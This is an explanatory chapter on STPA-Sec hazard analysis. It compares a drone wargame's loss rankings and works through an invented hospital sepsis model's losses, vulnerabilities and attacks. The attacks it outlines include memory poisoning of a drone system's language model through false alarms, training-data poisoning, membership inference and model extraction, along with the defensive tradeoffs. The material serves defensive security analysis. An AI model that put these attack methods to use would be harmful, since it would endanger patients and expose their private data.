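The attackers and defenders in the Software Engineering Institute's drone wargame named the same four losses but ordered them differently. The table compares their lists with the one Carter and colleagues drew up for their reconnaissance drone.

| Order | Defenders in the wargame | Attackers in the wargame | Carter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death or injury | Sensitive information | People or equipment lost because information was wrong or missing |
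| 2 | Equipment or property | The mission | Secret technology, knowledge or systems |
| 3 | The mission | Death or injury | People or equipment lost because the drone went out of control |
| 4 | Sensitive information | Equipment or property | |

Walsh and colleagues do not explain the two orders in their slides, but the orders presumably reflect each side's priorities. The defenders rank sensitive information last, and the attackers rank it first. Defenders shouldn't simply adopt the attackers' order, since a death is no more acceptable because the attacker wanted something else. But if defenders put most of their effort into preventing the losses they fear most, they may leave the attackers' preferred target poorly protected. Comparing the lists is an easy way to notice this.

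The defenders omitted the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable, although Carter and colleagues had listed "loss of control in unacceptable area" for a similar drone nine years earlier. Checking the new list against published analyses of similar systems might have caught the omission, even without an opposing team.

The attackers found useful attacks without knowing the drones' internal design. They reasoned that any such system must plan its mission, avoid obstacles, turn plans into actions, steer the drone, and recognize and remember what to report. All five responsibilities existed in the real design, which may explain why 20 of their 21 attacks were relevant. This suggests that keeping a design secret gives limited protection when outsiders can work out what the system has to do.

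Several attacks aimed to degrade the mission without destroying anything, for example by draining a drone's battery or overwhelming the human supervisor with alerts from many drones. Another would use false alarms to poison the memory of the system's language model. This could change the system's behavior without altering the weights or the training data, so neither a checksum nor carefully choosing training images would prevent it. One team's attack aimed at "loss of reputation", which neither team had included among its four losses.

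Of the 10 attacks that worked at least partly, 3 succeeded fully. The defenders had not anticipated 11 attacks, but the published totals don't show whether these included all 10 that worked, or none of them. The defenders would need better defenses if most successes came from attacks they had anticipated, but a better way of finding attacks if most came from attacks they had missed.

A single exercise can show that a team using STPA-Sec can miss a hazard, but not how often this happens. One team devised all 21 attacks for one system, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share of unanticipated attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 74 percent.

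None of the attacks named in the slides involved poisoned training data. A useful follow-up would let the attackers poison the vision model before the defenders received it. The defenders would then decide whether to accept the model, and the exercise could measure whether their constraints still protected the base if they did.

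## A worked list for a hospital warning system

The drones, the addiction clinic and the company selling access to a model each illustrate one or two kinds of loss, but a single system can face all of them. Suppose a hospital has trained a model to warn ward staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital and its analysis are invented.

The model was trained on the records of 20,000 patients on the hospital's cancer and transplant wards, where infections are especially dangerous. Every hour, it uses each current patient's vital signs and blood results to score their risk of sepsis in the next six hours from 0 to 1. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. Other hospitals pay to send their own patients' readings to a query interface, which returns the same kind of score.

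Such a product is realistic. *KAISEN* (2026) describes one company's sepsis model as among the most widely deployed clinical prediction tools in US hospitals.

### Stakeholders, boundary and exclusions

The analysts name these stakeholders:

- patients on wards that use the service, at this hospital and at its customers
- the 20,000 people in the training records
- people whom an outsider could mistake for one of those 20,000
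- ward staff
- the hospital's managers, who count on the income
- the customer hospitals

The hospital controls the training data, the weights, the alerts on its own wards, the query interface and the contracts with customers, so these are inside the system boundary. The customers' monitors, networks and staff are outside it. Harm to a customer's patients still counts as a loss, because a loss may involve things the designers don't control.

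The analysts also have to consider the customers' equipment. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAMD* that patients and hospitals often connect a medical model to other manufacturers' devices after buying it, and that the model's manufacturer may still be liable if false readings lead to harm. A tampered monitor at another hospital therefore belongs in the fourth step as a possible cause of a wrong score.

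The analysts write down three exclusions. The first is doctors' treatment decisions after a correct warning, which need their own analysis. The second is fines and lawsuits, which would follow from losses already on the list. The third is discoveries about whole groups, such as a blood marker that makes sepsis more likely, because the hospital wants to publish these. People with the marker might object to this exclusion.

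### Five losses

- L-1: A patient dies or suffers an injury.
- L-2: A ward goes without the warning service for more than an hour.
- L-3: Someone's private health information reaches an outsider, or an outsider comes to believe something false about their health.
- L-4: The hospital loses exclusive control over its warning technology.
- L-5: One group of patients gets markedly less protection than others.

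The one-hour limit in L-2 is for clinicians to judge, but research on sepsis models can inform their decision. On one collection of intensive-care records, the model in *SepsisLens* (2026) gave a median warning time of 6.3 hours. A one-hour outage could take up about 16 percent of that time, and a six-hour outage nearly all of it. Half the warnings gave less time than the median, so an outage could take up a larger share of it.

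An outage matters mainly because patients may die, which L-1 already covers. The hospital lists it separately because customers pay for continuous service and staff may check patients less often once they rely on alerts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives a precedent for using STPA to analyze a service's reliability. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service, and knowing about them sooner would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

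The second half of L-3 protects people whom an outsider mistakes for cancer patients. L-5 also overlaps with L-1, but listing it separately makes it harder to overlook a group that the model serves badly when its average performance is good. *KAISEN* notes that the risk of death from sepsis rises sharply with each hour of delay, so a group whose cases the model tends to miss is in more danger than one that only gets extra false alarms.

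### Six system-level vulnerabilities

| Vulnerability | Losses |
|---|---|
| V-1: The service gives no timely warning for a patient who is developing sepsis | L-1, L-5 |
| V-2: The service gives more warnings than staff can respond to | L-1 |
| V-3: The service is down, or staff cannot tell whether its warnings are fit to use | L-1, L-2 |
| V-4: The service has disclosed more than the agreed amount about a person in the training data | L-3 |
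| V-5: The service shows a current patient's readings or score to someone with no right to see them | L-3 |
| V-6: The service has released enough for an outsider to reproduce it | L-1, L-3, L-4 |

Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about seven to ten entries at this stage, so that a reviewer can still see what is missing.

V-2 refers to what staff can handle because, when staff time is limited, a model that is better at ranking patients by risk can still produce a less effective warning system. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) found this in a study of records from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, which were considering a commercial sepsis score for their alerts.

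V-6 is linked to the most losses. A rival with a copy of the model can sell a competing service. Someone else could use a copy to work out which false readings would suppress a warning, or to study the training data for as long as they like.

### Two rejected drafts

An early draft of the losses included "breach of the patient database", which specifies a component and one way to attack it. This entry would miss a customer with a valid account who worked out from the scores that somebody was a cancer patient, without touching the database. It would also count a break-in as a loss even if the intruder found only encrypted files and learned nothing. L-3 replaces this entry with the outcome patients care about.

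An early draft of the vulnerabilities included "the model's sensitivity falls below the specified 85 percent", where sensitivity is the share of septic patients for whom the model raises a warning. This describes a component departing from its specification, although the number makes it sound more rigorous than V-1. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that the specification is right. In outside testing at its recommended alert threshold, the widely deployed model that *KAISEN* mentions missed a large fraction of sepsis cases. A hospital that used exactly that threshold would have received no warning for those patients.

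The 85 percent figure could also hide L-5. If transplant patients make up a tenth of sepsis cases, the model could miss all of them, catch 95 percent of the rest and still score 85.5 percent overall. V-1 would not hide those misses, though the analysts will later have to decide how many to tolerate in each group.

### Three attacks

| Attack | How it could happen | Vulnerabilities | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
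| Membership inference | A life insurer holds an applicant's old blood results but does not know the reason for the tests. It submits them through a customer's account, and the scores suggest that the record was in the training data | V-4 | L-3 |
| Model extraction | A customer collects scores and uses them to build a competing model | V-6 | L-4, and possibly L-1 and L-3 |
| Poisoned dataset | A partner hospital supplies records for retraining in which someone has relabeled septic dialysis patients as healthy | V-1, then V-3 on discovery | L-1 and L-5, then L-2 |

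Disclosing that the applicant's record was in the training data is a loss here because the records came only from cancer and transplant wards, so anyone in the data had a serious illness.

Model extraction may be hard to tell apart from ordinary use. *SepsisLens* has about 91,000 parameters. If each score supplies one equation, an exact copy would need at least 91,000 scores. A 500-bed hospital that requests hourly scores for every bed receives 12,000 a day and would pass that number in eight days. This estimate is rough because the equations would be hard to solve and an approximate copy might need fewer scores. But a query limit low enough to prevent copying would probably also stop an honest hospital from monitoring its patients. The hospital may have to rely more on contracts and on watching for queries that don't look like real patients.

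*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) reports that developers often retrain sepsis models as patients and practices change. Each retraining gives an attacker a chance to poison the training data. Once the hospital discovers the poisoning, it may have to withdraw the model, so an attack on the data can also cause an outage.

### If the hospital publishes the weights

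Now suppose the hospital publishes the model's weights so that poorer hospitals can run it for free.

| Entry | Effect of publication |
|---|---|
| L-4, exclusive control | Vanishes, because the hospital has chosen to give it up |
| V-6, outsiders can reproduce the service | Vanishes, because reproduction is now the purpose |
| V-4, disclosure about people in the training data | Grows, because outsiders can examine the weights and test as often as they like |
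| V-1, no timely warning | Grows, because attackers can test false readings offline and faulty copies may stay in use |
| V-5, disclosure of current patients' data | Shrinks, because other hospitals no longer need to send in their patients' readings |
| V-3, service down or of doubtful quality | An outage now affects only this hospital, but others may never hear that the model is unfit |
| V-2, too many warnings | Changes little |

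If the analysts remove V-6, they have to move its links to patient injury and privacy into V-1 and V-4, because a copy would still make those harms possible. Otherwise, the list would omit them and the danger would grow.

The row for model extraction disappears from the table of attacks, and the other two attacks become more serious. The insurer no longer needs a customer's account, and the hospital can't limit the insurer's queries or round the scores. The file itself has to meet the agreed limit on disclosure on the day of publication. If the hospital later finds the mislabeled dialysis patients, it can correct its own model but can't recall the copies.

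Publication might also bring V-1 to light sooner, because outside researchers would not need the hospital's permission to test whether the model serves every group of patients well.

### Ranking the losses

The hospital's stakeholders might agree to rank death or injury (L-1) first, followed by unequal protection (L-5), privacy (L-3), the outage (L-2) and exclusive control (L-4). Few of them would have chosen this order on their own. A former patient who has hidden a cancer diagnosis from an employer may put privacy first, while the finance office may put exclusive control above a short outage. Attackers also have their own priorities, as in the drone wargame.

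The ranking is harder to apply to the vulnerabilities. If each takes the rank of its worst loss, V-1, V-2, V-3 and V-6 tie for first place, because all four can lead to a death. The team can reasonably break the tie by asking how much more has to go wrong before someone dies. A missed warning can lead directly to a death, but a copied model can do so only if an attacker uses it to design false readings and gets them into a monitor. The team therefore works on missed warnings first, but keeps the copied model on the list because the analysis assumes the worst case.

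A ranking also doesn't settle what to do when a measure against one loss makes another more likely. The hospital faces several such conflicts.

### Detailed scores

A nurse who has time to see only two patients needs exact scores, such as 0.91 and 0.62, to decide whom to see. Those scores also help an outsider who wants to copy the model or test whether a particular record was in its training data.

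The two needs require different amounts of precision. A score with six decimal places can take about a million values, so it carries at most about 20 bits. If the service reports only which of ten bands the score falls into, each answer carries at most 3.3 bits, and a plain alert carries at most one. An attacker who made full use of every answer would need about six times as many answers if the service reported bands instead of six decimal places.

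The nurse loses very little useful information with bands, because nobody would treat a patient differently for scoring 0.915 instead of 0.912. The nurse loses much more with a plain alert. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* criticizes warning systems that set thresholds from predictions alone and ignore how much staff can do. A customer that received only alerts could not move the threshold on a night when half its nurses were ill.

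The hospital could therefore give customers ten bands. This would slow an attacker but not stop one who persists, so V-4 and V-6 still need other constraints.

### Privacy noise

The noise that protects people in the training data can also make a model less accurate. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* describes an early medical example, in which Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) attacked a linear model that used clinical and genetic information to estimate each patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They used the attack to infer a person's genotype, and an existing method of adding privacy noise gave no meaningful guarantee against it.

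Warfarin leaves little room for error, so adding more noise, the obvious remedy, could injure patients by shifting the dose estimate in either direction. Too little warfarin can lead to a clot, and too much can lead to major bleeding. The right dose varies about tenfold between patients, according to *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*. Noise in a sepsis score carries a similar risk because a score that is too low triggers no warning, while scores that are too high add false alarms.

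Newer work gives some idea of how much this noise degrades a model's performance. *Fed-XLM-R* describes a model trained with different amounts of noise to sort mental-health messages into triage categories. A smaller ε means more noise. The last column of the table gives the earlier bound on membership inference at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. This calculation leaves out the small δ term and assumes that ε covers everything the model learned from one person.

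| ε | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 messages | Most members an attacker could identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.920 | 80 | No limit |
| 10 | 0.920 | 80 | No limit |
| 1 | 0.883 | 117 | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 0.806 | 194 | 0.11% |

*Fed-XLM-R* calls the accuracy loss at an ε of 1 minimal because the model keeps 96 percent of its original accuracy. By the same figures, the model makes 46 percent more errors, which is harder to call minimal if each error could involve someone in crisis.

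At an ε of 8 or more, accuracy stays within 1 percent of the noise-free model's. But at this false-positive rate, the bound stops limiting the attacker once ε exceeds about 6.9, so these settings guarantee almost no protection against this attack. They may still make attacks harder in practice.

These figures come from one model doing a different task, and a sepsis model could lose more accuracy or less. *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a review of privacy technologies, finds that noise does the most damage where the signal is weak, as in early cancer detection. The signal for sepsis may well be weak too, six hours before onset. The review also reports steeper accuracy losses for underrepresented groups, and *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* gives the same warning. Noise could therefore reduce the privacy loss (L-3) but worsen patient injury (L-1) and unequal protection (L-5).

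The noise protects the privacy of past patients but makes the model less accurate for future ones. Ranking death above privacy does not mean that the hospital should add no noise, because that reasoning could justify almost any disclosure that improved the model slightly. The hospital could start with measures that reduce accuracy very little, such as removing duplicate records and accepting queries only from hospitals under contract. It could then train versions with several values of ε, count the septic patients each version misses in every group, and present the results to representatives of both past and future patients, who could not decide from overall accuracy alone.

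### Whether to switch off a suspect model

If the hospital suspects poisoning, it can leave the model running and risk missed warnings, or switch it off and lose the service. The evidence may stay unclear for some time. *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems* (Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, 2021), which drew on 20 interviews across 15 organizations, found that managers struggle to tell a valid output from a hacked one. People use such systems partly to find patterns they didn't expect, so a surprising output is weak evidence of an attack. V-3 therefore includes warnings of unknown quality as well as an outage.

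A simpler fallback would ease the conflict. NewYork-Presbyterian's existing alerts use fixed clinical rules (the SIRS criteria) instead of a trained model. The invented hospital could keep such rules ready and switch to them at the first serious doubt about the model. They would probably give less warning than a good model, but poisoned training data can't affect them.

### Published lists

Some published analyses of medical devices concentrate on injury to patients. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) examines 15 devices, and every impact it lists is a wrong diagnosis, a wrong treatment or a surgical mistake. The list leaves out privacy and the manufacturer's technology, although the paper notes that draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration names data leakage and model stealing among the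 risks. The narrow list suits the paper's purpose, which is to study false data sent to a working model, but a hospital that also sells its model would need a broader one.

The SAMD tool, from the same research group, builds this choice into software. It searches the public CVE catalogue for flaws in the equipment around a machine-learning model, then uses a language model to select those that could let an attacker falsify the machine-learning model's inputs. For five devices, it retrieved 165 flaws and kept 57, of which the researchers confirmed 36. SAMD instructs the language model to reject any flaw that only discloses information or only blocks the service. The invented hospital could use SAMD to look for causes of missed and excessive warnings (V-1 and V-2), but the tool would discard flaws that could cause only an outage (V-3) or a leak of current patients' readings (V-5).

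The drone analysis by Walsh and colleagues covers sensitive information as well as physical harm, and the blue team's hazards include releasing information to an unauthorized entity, which resembles V-5. The analysis has no separate loss for the model or its training data, and no hazard like V-4 or V-6, where each answer is legitimate but combining the answers causes harm.

Two other applications of STPA-Sec to machine learning are less specific about losses in their public summaries. *A Systems Theory Approach to Cybersecuring a Supervised Machine Learning System* (Parada, 2023), an MIT master's thesis, covers supervised learning (learning from labeled examples) as a whole and offers general recommendations. Its abstract mentions resisting malicious actors but names no losses. A general analysis can help identify causes, since poisoned labels work in much the same way in a bank and a hospital.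 But it can't replace the discussion with stakeholders, who would rank a wrong loan decision and a missed case of sepsis very differently.

*Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec* (Harguess, 2025), a security conference talk, analyzes a decision-support system that combines generative and predictive models. Its abstract lists no losses either. Its examples of unsafe control actions are outputs that bypass validation, delayed feedback and interfaces that erode operators' trust. All of these could lead to a bad decision, but none involves a leak or a copied model. The proposed controls include human oversight and better feedback to operators. These could help a nurse question a strange score, but they would not reveal a customer who was copying the model.

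In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) produced a much longer list with help from a language model. For an app that recommends hiking trails, they identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Many of the losses are minor, such as a lack of personalization, and 145 are too many to rank carefully. The long list is still useful for checking a short one. For example, one of the 50 hazards is that users cannot withdraw consent or see their own records.

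The hospital's list has no entry for withdrawn consent. The analysts could add "the service still relies on the record of a patient who has withdrawn consent" as a seventh vulnerability, but they would have trouble tracing it to a loss. Nobody has died, the service is running, and no outsider has learned anything, so none of the five losses fits. The patient has lost a say in how the hospital uses their record, and the analysts would need to add that as a sixth loss. This loss would also give the hospital another reason to hesitate before publishing the model's weights, because it could retrain its own model without the patient's record but could not remove the record's influence from anyone else's copy.
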